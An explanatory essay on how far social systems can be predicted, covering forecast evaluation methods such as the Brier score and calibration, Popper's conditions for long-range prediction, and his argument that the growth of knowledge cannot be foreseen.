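# How far social systems can be predicted: Popper's conditions for prediction and the case against predictive models of society

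## What it means to predict a social system

The Austrian-born philosopher of science Karl Popper (1902–1994) argued that astronomers' ability to forecast solar eclipses precisely and long in advance gives no reason to expect that social scientists can forecast revolutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, his target was historicism, the view that social science should predict the course of history from its laws or trends. People who forecast elections and economies, or build computer simulations of societies, now debate how far social systems can be predicted. Some of their disagreement arises because they use the word "prediction" for several different things.

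A social system is a set of people and organisations whose actions depend on one another, such as a housing market, an electorate, a fishing port or a state. In a housing market, buyers look at what nearby houses sold for, later sellers look at what those buyers paid, and no one sets the resulting price level. Feedback loops like this, which no one controls, are a common reason for thinking that societies are hard to predict.

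Researchers model social systems in two main ways. Derbyshire and Beard, who help to edit the journal *Futures*, describe one as encoding relationships between variables, as an economist does with an equation that ties house prices to interest rates. The other starts from individual cases and lets the overall outcome emerge from their interactions. An agent-based model, for example, is a computer simulation in which many separately represented actors (the agents) follow rules and interact. The programmer writes the agents' rules, sets a starting position, runs the program and records what happens to the whole system.

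The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, from around 1970, is a very small example. Schelling placed two kinds of household on a grid. At each step a household stays if enough of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise it moves. Schelling found that households wanting as few as 30 per cent of their neighbours to be of their own kind could end up in sharply separate districts, although the model has no rule about districts. Later models are often far larger, with agents that earn, vote, trade or catch diseases, but they work on the same principle.

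### What counts as a prediction

Bruce Edmonds, a specialist in agent-based modelling at Manchester Metropolitan University, and his colleagues define prediction strictly enough for the definition to be useful. They say that to predict is to "reliably" anticipate some well-defined aspect of data that is "not currently known", to a "useful degree of accuracy". Each of these conditions excludes something that people often count as prediction.

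Reliable prediction requires a record over several cases, because a pundit who forecasts a crash every year will be right in the year of the crash. It also requires some idea of the conditions under which the method works, so that users can tell whether the next case is suitable. A reliable method can still miss sometimes, and the people who rely on its forecasts can decide beforehand what share of misses they will accept.

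A prediction concerns something "not currently known" to the predictor, whether or not it has already happened. In the 1840s the astronomers Adams and Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unseen planet must lie. Neptune already existed, but its discovery still confirmed a prediction. An economist who builds a model today that reproduces the 2008 financial crisis has not predicted it, however close the match, because the economist knew about the crisis when choosing what to put in the model.

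What counts as a "useful degree of accuracy" depends on the user and the situation. A forecast of a party's vote share that is right to within three points is accurate enough to call a landslide but not a close race. This makes the definition partly subjective. One user may accept as a prediction what another rejects, and the same user may later change their mind. Forecasters can address this by stating in advance what accuracy would be good enough, as Edmonds and his colleagues would like modellers to do.

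Modellers also use the word in a weaker sense, often writing that a model "predicts" a result when they mean only that the program produced it. Any program's output is a prediction in this sense, but a reader from outside the field will naturally take the word as a claim about the world.

### Fit, explanation and exploration

A close match to past data is the most common substitute for prediction. Adding enough adjustable parameters to a model will produce such a match. For example, a polynomial of degree nine can pass exactly through ten yearly unemployment figures, but its value for the eleventh year will usually be absurd. The curve fits perfectly because it is flexible enough to pass through any ten numbers.

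Explanation is different from prediction. Physicists could use the gas laws to predict how a gas expands when heated long before they knew that molecules were responsible. Darwin's theory explained a great deal about why species change but gave him little ability to forecast any particular change. A simulation explains an outcome by showing a possible causal chain that leads to it from a starting position through the mechanisms in the program. Other chains may lead to the same outcome, and the simulation does not rule them out.

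Researchers disagree about whether an explanation must predict anything to be good. Joshua Epstein, a pioneer of agent-based modelling, argued in 2008 that predictive capacity should play only a minor role in judging an explanation. *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* rejects this view as contrary to centuries of scientific practice, and attributes it to a mistaken fear that agent-based models need defending because they do not necessarily forecast events. The two sides seem partly to mean different things by prediction. An explanation of a bank run that cites a rumour and thin reserves need not predict the day of the run, but it does imply that rumours endanger banks with thin reserves more than banks with ample ones. If that proved false, it would be evidence against the explanation.

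Hofman, Sharma and Watts, in *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (2017), warn that people use "understanding" both for the feeling of having made sense of an event and for success in accounting for observed regularities. Either can occur without the other, and the feeling comes easily once the outcome is known.

Exploration means finding out what could happen. Schelling's model is an example. It refuted the assumption that sharp segregation must come from strong prejudice, but left open what had caused segregation in any actual city. Edmonds and ní Aodha (2019) make the same distinction for government in *Using Agent-Based Modelling to Inform Policy*. Officials often want a "what if" analysis that lists the policy options, predicts the costs and benefits of each, and chooses the best. This requires conditional predictions, such as "if X happens, Y will follow". Edmonds and ní Aodha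 would rather use simulations to discover ways in which a policy might go wrong. If X happens and Y does not, the conditional prediction is refuted, but the claim that Y might follow is not.

### The forms a prediction can take

A prediction can take several forms, including a single number, a range and a probability. A single number, such as "unemployment will be 5.2 per cent next December", is a demanding form because it will almost certainly be off by something, and the forecaster has to say how much error is tolerable. A range, such as "between 4.5 and 6 per cent", includes that tolerance but is uninformative if it is too wide. A probability, such as "a 30 per cent chance that unemployment passes 6 per cent", makes the forecaster's uncertainty explicit, but the result from a single December can't prove it wrong, so a fair test needs many such forecasts.

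Weaker claims can still be useful. A finance ministry may only need to know the direction of a change ("it will rise"). Ruling out an outcome ("it will not pass 10 per cent") may also be enough, if somebody was worried about that outcome. A forecast that makes every possible result equally likely helps nobody. All these forms meet Edmonds's definition as long as an observer can check them unambiguously once the outcome is known.

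### How to judge a forecast

Forecasters have developed checks for their own work, and Hassan, Arroyo and colleagues (2013), in *Asking the Oracle*, drew on that tradition to write guidelines for agent-based modellers. The most basic check is the out-of-sample test, in which the modeller compares the model with data that played no part in building or adjusting it. When data are plentiful, Hofman and colleagues recommend dividing them into three parts: a training set to fit the candidate models, a validation set to choose between them, and a test set to report the final result. The test set should be used only once, because a researcher who tries twenty models on it and publishes the best has in effect fitted to it, and the reported accuracy may fall sharply on fresh data.

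Edmonds and his colleagues are stricter still. They argue that if the modeller could have seen the test data, an outsider cannot know whether the model was quietly readjusted to fit it, and that journals' reluctance to publish failures makes this problem worse. They would suspend judgement until the model has predicted data that the modeller did not have. Only this version of the test does not depend on trusting the modeller, though it may seem harsh on careful researchers.

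A model's accuracy means little without a baseline, a simple forecast that the model has to beat. Hofman and colleagues cite a study of 50,000 mobile phone users who, in any given hour, were at their most-visited location 70 per cent of the time. A model that locates people correctly 70 per cent of the time is therefore no more accurate than guessing that everyone is at their most-visited location for that hour. For economic series, the usual baseline is a forecast of no change.

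The choice of measure can also change how accurate a model appears. The same study took Twitter posts from February 2015 that linked to the 100 most popular websites, and used one simple model to forecast how widely each post would spread, based on the past reach of the person who posted it. A researcher who used a subset of the data and measured how often the model ranked a successful post above an unsuccessful one could call the forecasts "extremely accurate". Another researcher, scoring the forecast size of the spread over all the data, could just as properly report that 60 per cent of the variance remained unexplained.

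Accuracy also depends on the forecast horizon, the time between the forecast and the event. Forecasting a film's takings a week ahead is a different task from forecasting them a year ahead. Some researchers watch a post's first hours before forecasting how far it will spread. They do much better than those who forecast before the post is published, but they have shown only that they can detect a success early, not whether they could have predicted it beforehand.

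The standard measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is zero, and lower is better. If a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the first two happen, the forecaster's score is about 0.10. A baseline forecaster who always says 0.5 would score 0.25.

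| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error | Squared error of "always 0.5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Average | | | 0.097 | 0.25 |

The forecaster has removed about 61 per cent of the baseline's error, but three events are far too few to support a conclusion. If the first event had not happened, its squared error would have been 0.64, the average would have risen to about 0.297, and the uninformed baseline would have done better.

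Over many forecasts, a forecaster scores best by stating the true probability. If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so forecasts that are too extreme or too cautious both score worse. The second term is beyond the forecaster's control. For a fair coin it is 0.25, so nobody can beat "always 0.5" in the long run. Hofman and colleagues argue that the more a social outcome resembles the roll of a die, and the less it resembles the return of Halley's Comet, the lower the ceiling on any model's accuracy. For most social systems nobody knows where that ceiling is, so a poor score may mean that the model is poor or that the outcome is unpredictable.

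Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70 per cent of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance occur. A well-calibrated forecaster may still be unable to tell which events are more likely than others. If 30 of 100 shaky governments fall within a year, a forecaster who gave each one a 30 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, but has not distinguished between them and has a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). A second forecaster gives 50 of the governments a 10 per cent chance of falling, and 5 fall. The same forecaster gives the other 50 a 50 per cent chance, and 25 fall. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but scores 0.17, and the forecasts are much more useful because they show which governments are at greater risk.

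### The positions

Popper argued that long-range prediction needs a system that is isolated (nothing outside disturbs it enough to matter), stationary (the relations that govern it stay the same) and recurrent (it repeatedly passes through similar states). He therefore concluded that nobody can prophesy the history of modern society. Nate Silver, the American known for forecasting presidential elections, holds that forecasting works in some fields and fails in others. Edmonds (2023), in *The practice and rhetoric of prediction*, holds that social systems are extremely difficult to predict, and that modellers should avoid giving any impression of predictive ability until repeated and independent checks have confirmed it. Others, including Hofman and colleagues, hold that human behaviour ranges from highly regular to wildly unpredictable, so predictability has to be assessed separately for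 each outcome.

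## Popper's argument that long-range prediction needs an isolated, stationary and recurrent system

In 1948 Popper addressed the Tenth International Congress of Philosophy in Amsterdam on "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences". He later reprinted the address as chapter 16 of *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962). Many English physicists and biologists were Marxists at the time, and Popper thought Marxism attracted them partly because it claimed to predict as the natural sciences do. He wanted to show that this claim was false.

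Popper's main example of historicism was Marxism, but he was attacking a much older idea, which he found in Hesiod, Heraclitus and Plato, and later in Hegel, Auguste Comte and John Stuart Mill. Popper says historicists model social science on the successful prediction of eclipses. They think a social scientist in 1780 who knew half as much about society as the Babylonian astrologers knew about the sky should have been able to predict the French Revolution. They also think politicians should ease the arrival of whatever social scientists predict.

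A revolution brings suffering and destroys institutions, and Popper argued that it makes sense as a means to a better society only if the revolutionary already knows that a better society will follow. Marx's own forecasts gave little reason for such confidence. In *Capital* he expected the passage from capitalism to socialism to be much less long and violent than the industrial revolution had been, and Popper remarked that few Marxists would now call that forecast a success. But a failed forecast might only mean that Marx had made a mistake, which a better Marxist could correct. Popper wanted to show more generally that nobody could have a scientific basis for forecasts of this kind.

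### Conditional prediction and prophecy

Popper accepts that every theoretical science makes predictions, and that some social sciences are theoretical. But ordinary scientific predictions are conditional. A physicist can tell us that a boiler will explode under certain conditions. An economist can tell us that a black market will develop if goods are short, the government controls prices and nobody effectively punishes illegal trade. The economist is not predicting that any government will control prices.

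A prophecy has no "if" in it. The word sounds like an insult, but Popper counts the forecast of an eclipse as a prophecy, and a perfectly scientific one. What matters is how the forecaster arrived at it. Somebody may have dreamt it, and it may even come true by accident. Or the forecaster may have derived it from a conditional prediction by adding the fact that the condition holds. Popper's example is a physician who has diagnosed scarlet fever:

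1. If a patient has scarlet fever, a certain kind of rash will appear.
2. This patient has scarlet fever.
3. So this patient will develop the rash.

Logicians call this form of inference *modus ponens*. Someone who doubts the medical rule or the diagnosis loses this reason to expect the rash.

The physician can predict the rash in one step because it will appear within days. Forecasting the state of a country in fifty years takes a long chain of steps, with each year's conditions leading to the next year's. At every step the forecaster has to assume that the conditions still hold, without being able to check.

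Popper states his three conditions in a single sentence and does not derive them, but each has a role in a long-range prediction built from a chain of steps. Isolation keeps outside events from disrupting the chain. Stationarity means that the same rule governs every step. Recurrence means that the forecaster has been able to observe similar steps many times, and so to learn the rule and test it.

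A small yearly chance that a forecast's assumptions fail can become a large one over decades. Suppose the assumptions have a 95 per cent chance of holding in any given year, independently of other years. The chance that they hold throughout is then about 60 per cent over ten years and about 8 per cent over fifty. A forecaster can therefore have good grounds for a one-year forecast and almost none for a fifty-year forecast made with the same rule. If the yearly chance were 99.9 per cent, the assumptions would have about a 95 per cent chance of holding for fifty years.

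Popper then claims that historicists do not derive their prophecies from conditional predictions, and that they could not do so because modern society is "surely not" an isolated, stationary and recurrent system.

### Planets, life cycles and societies

The solar system meets these conditions because of what Popper calls an accident. Immense regions of empty space shield it from almost all outside interference, and its planets repeat their movements. Newton's laws also apply to systems that do not repeat themselves, but they are much less useful for long-range prediction there. Even a physicist who knows mechanics well can't say where a particular leaf will land on a windy day. *Revisiting Popper* (2009) adds the example of a planetary system that is still forming, whose future an observer could not forecast as astronomers forecast ours. Eclipse forecasts therefore depend as much on the unusual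 layout of our solar system as on physics. Historicists treated this rare case as typical of natural science.

Living things come close to meeting the conditions. A biologist can predict that a healthy tadpole will turn into a frog, because countless tadpoles have already done so. The species is still evolving, but so slowly that the biologist can ignore it over one animal's lifetime. Popper calls such systems "semi-stationary". The forecast would lose its basis over millions of years. Popper also denies that any law fixes the direction of evolution, and holds that there is only the historical fact that plants and animals have changed.

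Popper's argument about society relies mainly on the claim that most social development is not repetitive. Scientific discoveries, for example, can create situations very different from any before them. He argued separately that no society can foresee its own future discoveries. He says little about isolation in 1948, but societies are not isolated either. A drought, an epidemic or a foreign invasion can change a country's course, and a model of that country's politics will usually leave them out.

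### Laws and trends

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, Popper argues that historicists mistake trends for laws. A historicist might cite trends such as growing production, larger states and improving technology to argue that history plainly has a direction, so nobody needs this chain of conditional predictions. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints the main passages of Popper's argument.

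A law is a claim about every case of a certain kind. In Popper's example, to explain why a thread broke, we need a law, such as "any thread of a given structure breaks when it carries more than one pound." We also need facts about the particular case, which he calls initial conditions: this thread had that structure, and somebody hung two pounds on it. The law and the initial conditions together imply that the thread will break.

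A trend only describes what happened over some period. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, laws and trends differ in logical form, because a law is a universal statement and a trend is a statement about something in particular. For example, "Output per worker rose throughout the nineteenth century" can be true without implying anything about the twentieth.

Popper allows that someone might guess a true law after seeing a single case. But the guess must be tested on new cases before scientists should take it seriously, and human history has happened only once. In a comparison that Farnam Street also reprints, Popper says that someone who had seen only one caterpillar could not predict that it would become a butterfly, however carefully they studied its development.

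Some trends do have explanations, and these give forecasters more to go on because they then know which conditions keep the trend going. Popper's example is Marx's trend towards the accumulation of means of production, which he says we should hardly expect to continue if the population were shrinking rapidly. He argues that historicists go wrong by believing in "absolute trends", which depend on no conditions. He recommends trying hard to imagine circumstances in which a trend would disappear, and he accuses historicists of a poverty of imagination because they can't do this for their favourite trend.

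Popper does not deny that trends exist or that observing them is useful, but a forecaster who can't explain a trend can't tell when it is about to end. This problem remains even if, as a defender of historical forecasting could argue, such forecasters have only ever claimed to project present tendencies.

Popper names Mill as one of those who confused laws with trends, which seems partly unfair. In *A System of Logic* (1843), Mill criticises thinkers who compare the state of humanity at different past times, find a regularity, and imagine that it is "the law of its changes, not only past but also to come". Much like Popper, he reasons that social causes combine in different proportions in almost every age and country, so he does not expect their overall result to follow a steady progression. He applies this reasoning to the claims that population grows faster than the food supply and that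 inequality tends to increase. Popper's complaint applies better to Mill's belief in a general tendency towards a better and happier state, which Mill hoped to connect with the laws of psychology.

Popper's reading of Marx is similarly disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Hudelson argued in 1980 that Marx did not confuse trends with laws and did not hold many of the views that Popper called historicist. If Hudelson is right, Popper misread Marx, but the distinction between laws and trends is not affected.

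### A worked example

A very small model shows what each of the three conditions does. Suppose that a fishing port starts with 60 boats. Every year a fifth of the boats leave the fleet, and 20 new ones join. If *y* is the number of boats this year, then

*y*(next) = 0.8*y* + 20.

This gives 68 boats after one year, 74.4 after two and 79.5 after three. (The fractions make sense if we read the figures as averages.) Growth slows because a fifth of the fleet leaves each year, so more boats leave as the fleet grows. At 100 boats, 20 leave and 20 join, so the fleet stays there. The gap between the fleet and 100 shrinks by a fifth each year, so after *n* years the fleet is 100 − 40 × 0.8ⁿ, which is 95.7 after ten years.

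Now suppose that the system is not stationary. Just after the forecaster has finished, the owners set up a cooperative to share repair bills, and from then on only a tenth of the boats leave each year, so the 0.8 becomes 0.9. The fleet in the third year is 97.9 instead of 79.5, and it now grows towards 200. The change came from inside the port, so even a perfectly isolated port can fail to be stationary.

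Suppose instead that the relations stay the same but the port is not isolated, and a storm sinks 30 boats in the second year. The fleet falls to 44.4 boats, and a year later it is 55.5 instead of 79.5.

Finally, suppose that the port is isolated and stationary, but the forecaster has seen only one year of it, in which the fleet went from 60 to 68. "Add 8 boats each year" fits this observation exactly as well as the true rule does, and so do any number of other rules. After ten years "add 8" gives 140 boats, and the true rule gives 95.7. Someone who treats the fleet's growth as a law is making the mistake Popper describes.

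| Boats in the port | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, 0.8*y* + 20 | 60 | 68 | 74.4 | 79.5 | 95.7 | 100 |
| Cooperative (0.8 becomes 0.9) | 60 | 74 | 86.6 | 97.9 | 151.2 | 200 |
| Storm in year 2 | 60 | 68 | 44.4 | 55.5 | 90.7 | 100 |
| "Add 8 each year" | 60 | 68 | 76 | 84 | 140 | no limit |

The forecast error caused by the cooperative grows from 6 boats in the first year to about 55 in the tenth. The storm causes an error of 30 boats at once, which shrinks every year and is 5 by the tenth. In this port, a single outside shock causes a larger error in a three-year forecast than in a thirty-year one, because the fleet always moves back towards 100. Other rules would preserve or magnify the shock, so this result does not hold for social systems in general.

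The conditions can also work against each other. Suppose the port had been so well isolated that its records showed a constant fleet of 100. Those records would not help forecasters choose between 0.8*y* + 20 and 0.9*y* + 10, because both rules keep a fleet of 100 at 100. A storm that cut the fleet to 70 would separate them, since the first rule gives 76 boats a year later and the second gives 73. Forecasters often need occasional disturbances to learn how a system works.

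### What Popper leaves to social science

Popper thought social science could be useful without making prophecies. Physics, similarly, does not get its main usefulness from eclipse forecasts. He thought people concluded that social science was useless only if they had been historicists to begin with. He quotes the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who held that uncertainty limits the practical usefulness of the social sciences, and treats him as a disappointed historicist.

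Popper even allows some historical foresight. New tyrannies and religions tend to arise in somewhat similar ways, so a student of history who compares earlier cases may, "to a limited degree", recognise the conditions for another. The essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* notes a similar concession in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, where Popper says his case against historicism is compatible with testing economic theories by predicting what will happen under certain conditions.

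Popper thought the main task of theoretical social science was to trace the unintended consequences of intentional actions. Someone who urgently wants to buy a house in a district does not want prices there to rise, but their own entry into the market tends to raise them. Economists can check this conditional prediction because buyers enter housing markets all the time.

Economists can turn such knowledge into rules about what nobody can do. Popper compares these rules to the second law of thermodynamics, which an engineer can read as a warning that no machine will be 100 per cent efficient. One of his social examples is "You cannot, without increasing productivity, raise the real income of the working population". He offers another, "You cannot have a full employment policy without inflation", as a promising but open hypothesis.

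These examples are weaker than the one from physics. If wages rise from 50 to 55 per cent of an unchanged output, and the number of workers stays the same, real wages rise by a tenth with no gain in productivity. The rule about wages therefore also needs the condition that the division between wages and profits does not change. The rule about inflation is hard to test until somebody says how much inflation it means. In 2019 the United States had its lowest unemployment in about fifty years with inflation near 2 per cent. Some economists would call that a counterexample, but others would say that 2 per cent counts as inflation. Popper could welcome these objections, because they show that people can examine and correct such rules, which they can't do with a prophecy about the end of capitalism.

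Because nobody can foresee everything a reform will do, Popper advises reformers to change one thing at a time, look for unwanted effects, and correct them. He calls this piecemeal social engineering. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he points out that people run small social experiments all the time, such as opening a shop, or standing in a theatre queue and learning to book ahead next time. A new sales tax or a new kind of health insurance is a larger experiment. If a government remakes a whole society at once, so many things change together that nobody can tell which measure caused which result. The government will also have to ignore many complaints, including reasonable ones.

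Popper wanted reformers to attack the worst and most urgent evils "one by one", because people know misery from experience and can agree about it more easily than about an ideal society. The method works best when the effects of a reform appear quickly. A change to pension rules may take thirty years to show its main results, and by then so much else will have changed that the reformer is not much better placed than the planner Popper criticises.

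### How far the argument reaches

Popper applies the three conditions only to long-term prophecies, but the conditional predictions he favours need some of them too. In the fishing port example, the storm makes the unconditional forecast of 79.5 boats wrong. The conditional forecast, that if a storm cuts the fleet to 44.4 boats there will be about 55 a year later, still holds. It needs the port to be undisturbed only for the year after the storm.

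Stationarity is different because a change in the rule upsets both kinds of forecast. If the owners set up their cooperative straight after the storm, there will be 60 boats a year later instead of about 55. An economist who says that price controls lead to black markets also assumes that people will keep behaving roughly as they did in the cases from which economists learned the rule. So conditional predictions can also fail when society changes, though they usually cover a shorter time, in which less can change.

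Recurrence also matters to both kinds of forecast, but the particular system need not repeat itself. A physicist can forecast that half of a sample of caesium-137 will have decayed in about thirty years, although that sample will never return to its earlier state, because physicists learned the rule from other samples. Likewise, someone who has watched a hundred other caterpillars can predict how this one will develop. Forecasters need enough similar cases, and there are many elections, bankruptcies and house sales but only one world history.

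All three conditions are matters of degree, as Popper's wording ("well-isolated", "semi-stationary") suggests. Even the solar system meets them imperfectly. The Earth's rotation slows irregularly, so an astronomer can be surer that an eclipse will happen a few thousand years from now than of where it will be visible. Some parts of society meet the conditions quite well for a while. An education ministry can forecast how many children will start school in four years, because those children have already been born, and only migration, early deaths or a change in the school starting age could alter the number much.

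Popper's premises therefore leave open the possibility of forecasting some things about society decades ahead. But a forecaster who claims to do so must explain why that particular system will stay undisturbed and unchanged for so long, and where the evidence for the rule behind the forecast came from. The historicists he had in mind gave no such explanation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stronger form of the argument, in which every event in human history is novel and unique, and unconditional scientific prophecies about history are therefore impossible in principle. This version goes further than the 1948 address and is harder to defend, because even a predictable event such as an eclipse is unique if we describe it in enough detail. Prediction depends on whether events resemble one another in the respects that a forecaster cares about, and Popper admits that some historical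 events do.

Marxist critics object that Popper is too skeptical about social laws. In *Understanding History*, the American Marxist Novack groups him with positivists who doubt that there are sociological laws at all. This describes Popper poorly, since he offers the rule about black markets as an example of social science. The description better fits *Revisiting Popper*, which holds that societies are not law-governed systems and that we should not expect exact and comprehensive theories of them. Hudelson's objection is more serious. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, he says that Popper has not shown that there can be no laws of social development, or that we could not know them. He seems to be right on the first point. The caterpillar argument shows that one run of history can't confirm such a law, but it leaves open whether one exists. A historicist who wanted to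 rely on such a law would still have to find other cases to test it on.

A system can be isolated, stationary and recurrent, as Popper requires, and still be impossible to predict far ahead, because small errors in measuring its present state may grow. One example is a rule that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) at each step. The rule never changes and nothing outside disturbs it. After eight steps, a starting value of 0.300 gives 0.448, while 0.301 gives 0.719. In the fishing port, by contrast, errors shrink, and miscounting by one boat at the start changes the forecast ten years later by only about a tenth of a boat.

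The historicist's best chance of finding more cases is to break history into parts and compare them, for example one revolution with another. Popper permits this, but there are few revolutions to compare, and they are not independent. Unlike tadpoles, revolutionaries can learn from earlier cases. The Bolsheviks, for example, studied the French Revolution closely and worried about producing a Napoleon. Popper called the related case, in which a prediction affects the predicted event, the "Oedipus effect", after the legend in which a prophecy helps to bring about the killing it foretells.

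## Popper's argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Popper's three conditions give anyone who forecasts history good reason to expect failure, but a determined historicist can still hope that some part of history meets them. Popper saw this himself. In the preface he wrote for *The Poverty of Historicism* in 1957, he admitted that his earlier arguments had shown historicism to be a poor method without refuting it. He now thought he could refute it "for strictly logical reasons". Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, reprints the argument, which has five steps:

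1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no "theoretical history", a social science that would do for history what theoretical physics does for nature.
5. So historicists are aiming at something impossible, and historicism collapses.

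Popper expected even Marxists to accept the first step, since someone who thinks that ideas are only by-products of economic conditions can still agree that the steam engine changed the world. Popper called the second step decisive.

### Why a predictor cannot fully predict itself

Popper found the second step convincing even without a proof. If knowledge grows, nobody can know today what people will only learn tomorrow. Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), retells an example he credits to Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, spokes and hub, and has thereby invented the wheel, so nobody can invent it later.

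Popper conceded that this was not a proof, but he said he had a proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He had published an early version in 1950 in a paper on indeterminism in quantum and classical physics. According to the Online Archive of California, the paper grew out of a talk he gave in November 1948, three months after the Amsterdam address. The fullest version is in *The Open Universe*, which he had mostly finished by 1962 but did not publish until 1982.

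In both works, Popper argued against Laplace's idea that an intelligence that knew every law of nature and the position and velocity of every particle could calculate the whole future. He wanted to refute this even for a world that obeys Newton's physics, with no quantum randomness. He insisted that the predictor must be part of the world it predicts. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács traces Popper's reasoning to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and Masrani notes that Popper credited the proof technique to Alan Turing.

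In plain steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a machine knows the laws of nature, its own design and its own present state, and never makes a mistake.
2. On Monday somebody asks it for a complete account of what it will have calculated by Friday.
3. The machine will spend some of that time working on this very question, so a complete account has to include the work of producing the account.
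4. To find out what that work will lead to, the machine has to follow its own operations one after another, and following each one takes it at least one operation.
5. So it can't get ahead of itself. It finishes on Friday at the earliest, when the answer is no longer a prediction.

It is like Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who takes a year to write about the first day of his life.

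The fourth step is too strong, because a machine can sometimes use a shortcut to predict its own output. A machine that prints the date every morning can compute on Monday what it will print on Friday. But no shortcut works for every machine. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, a programmer could use it to write another that checks whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite of what the check predicts.

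Takács describes a physical version of the same trick. An all-knowing computer must predict which of two bulbs, red or blue, will light at noon by pressing the matching button at 11:59. A simple circuit detects which button the computer has pressed and lights the other bulb. The computer can't press the right button even though it knows exactly how the circuit works. If the circuit were wired to light the matching bulb instead, the computer would always be right.

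Popper extended the result from one machine to a "society" of predictors that exchange information. Scientists who read one another's papers form one large predictor in this sense. He concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge, which is the second step of his argument.

I think the main problem with the proof is its scope rather than its validity, because it rules out only complete and certain self-prediction. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, found it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future "with certainty". But few historicists ever claimed certainty about every detail. Later results of this kind have the same limit. Scientific American describes a proof by the computer scientist David Wolpert that in any universe, whatever its laws, there are facts that the inhabitants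 can't learn by experiment or predict by computation. The proof doesn't establish whether those facts include social events such as the date of the next revolution.

### Predicting that a discovery will come

The wheel suits Popper's argument unusually well, because describing a wheel is most of the work of inventing one. Other inventions are easier to describe than to make. According to Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, some people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set. Knowing what it would do was enough for them to start thinking about how it might affect newspapers and theatres.

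Scientists also predict some of their own future results, and Popper admired them for it. In 1915 Einstein used scientific methods to predict how far the sun's gravity should bend starlight, and British astronomers first measured the bending in 1919. So the second step can't mean that every future result is unpredictable. Popper could answer that Einstein's theory was already part of the knowledge of 1915. On this view, nobody in 1915 could have predicted which theory physicists would have turned to if the measurement had contradicted Einstein's.

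Forecasters can sometimes say roughly when a discovery will come. In early 2020 American health officials hoped for a Covid-19 vaccine within 12 to 18 months, and British regulators authorised one that December. The forecasters knew the problem, the available methods and the amount of money behind them. Where there are many similar discoveries, a forecaster can use their rate. The US Food and Drug Administration approved between 37 and 59 new drugs in every year from 2017 to 2024, so somebody who knew nothing about the molecules could have guessed about 50 each year and done fairly well. In 2016, though, it approved only 22. A forecast from a rate assumes that the rate will last, so it needs a stationary system, like any other forecast.

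The second step is therefore true of the content of new theories and of inventions like the wheel, but it is much weaker as a claim about whether and when a discovery will happen.

### Artificial fertiliser as a test case

*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) uses Thomas Malthus to illustrate the move from the second step to the third. Malthus expected population to outgrow the food supply, but he could not have known what farmers and scientists would later learn about growing more food. A century after Malthus first published his essay, the British chemist William Crookes had the same worry, but his forecast included a future discovery.

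In 1898 Crookes told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that demand for wheat would exceed supply by about 1931. Wheat needs nitrogen, and the main source of nitrogen fertiliser was a limited deposit of nitrate in Chile. Air is mostly nitrogen, but in a form that wheat can't use. Crookes said chemists would have to convert it, and expected them to use electric arcs powered by cheap hydroelectricity.

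Crookes was right that chemists would succeed within a few decades. A Norwegian company was making fertiliser with electric arcs by 1905, but a different method prevailed. In 1909 Fritz Haber made ammonia by passing nitrogen and hydrogen over a catalyst at high pressure, and Carl Bosch turned this into an industrial process, now called the Haber–Bosch process, which began production in 1913. Crookes could not have described it in 1898 without coming close to inventing it.

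He could have predicted some of its social effects without knowing the method. Farmers already knew from Chilean nitrate that more nitrogen gives bigger harvests, so "if chemists make nitrogen fertiliser cheap, harvests will rise" was a safe conditional prediction. By common estimates, nearly half of the people alive today eat food grown with Haber–Bosch nitrogen. The Chilean government then got around half its revenue from taxing nitrate exports, so it was about as safe to predict that its treasury would suffer if chemists made nitrate more cheaply than Chile could mine it. The Chilean industry collapsed after the First World War.

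The military effect was harder to foresee because it depended on when the discovery came. Every chemist knew that explosives also need nitrates. When the British navy cut Germany off from Chile's nitrates in 1914, Germany had had a working ammonia plant for about a year, and it went on to make much of its ammunition from synthetic nitrogen. If the discovery had come ten years later, Germany might have run short of shells early in the war. Even a forecast that dated the invention to within a decade, which is very good for such forecasts, would have been almost no help to a general in 1898 trying to foresee Germany's supply of shells.

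Crookes was also wrong about wheat. There was a glut in 1931, mainly because farmers in North America and elsewhere had ploughed up new land and bought tractors, not because of fertiliser. He had allowed for the discovery that interested him but missed the other changes, which seems to me the most common way such forecasts fail.

### How much of history depends on new knowledge

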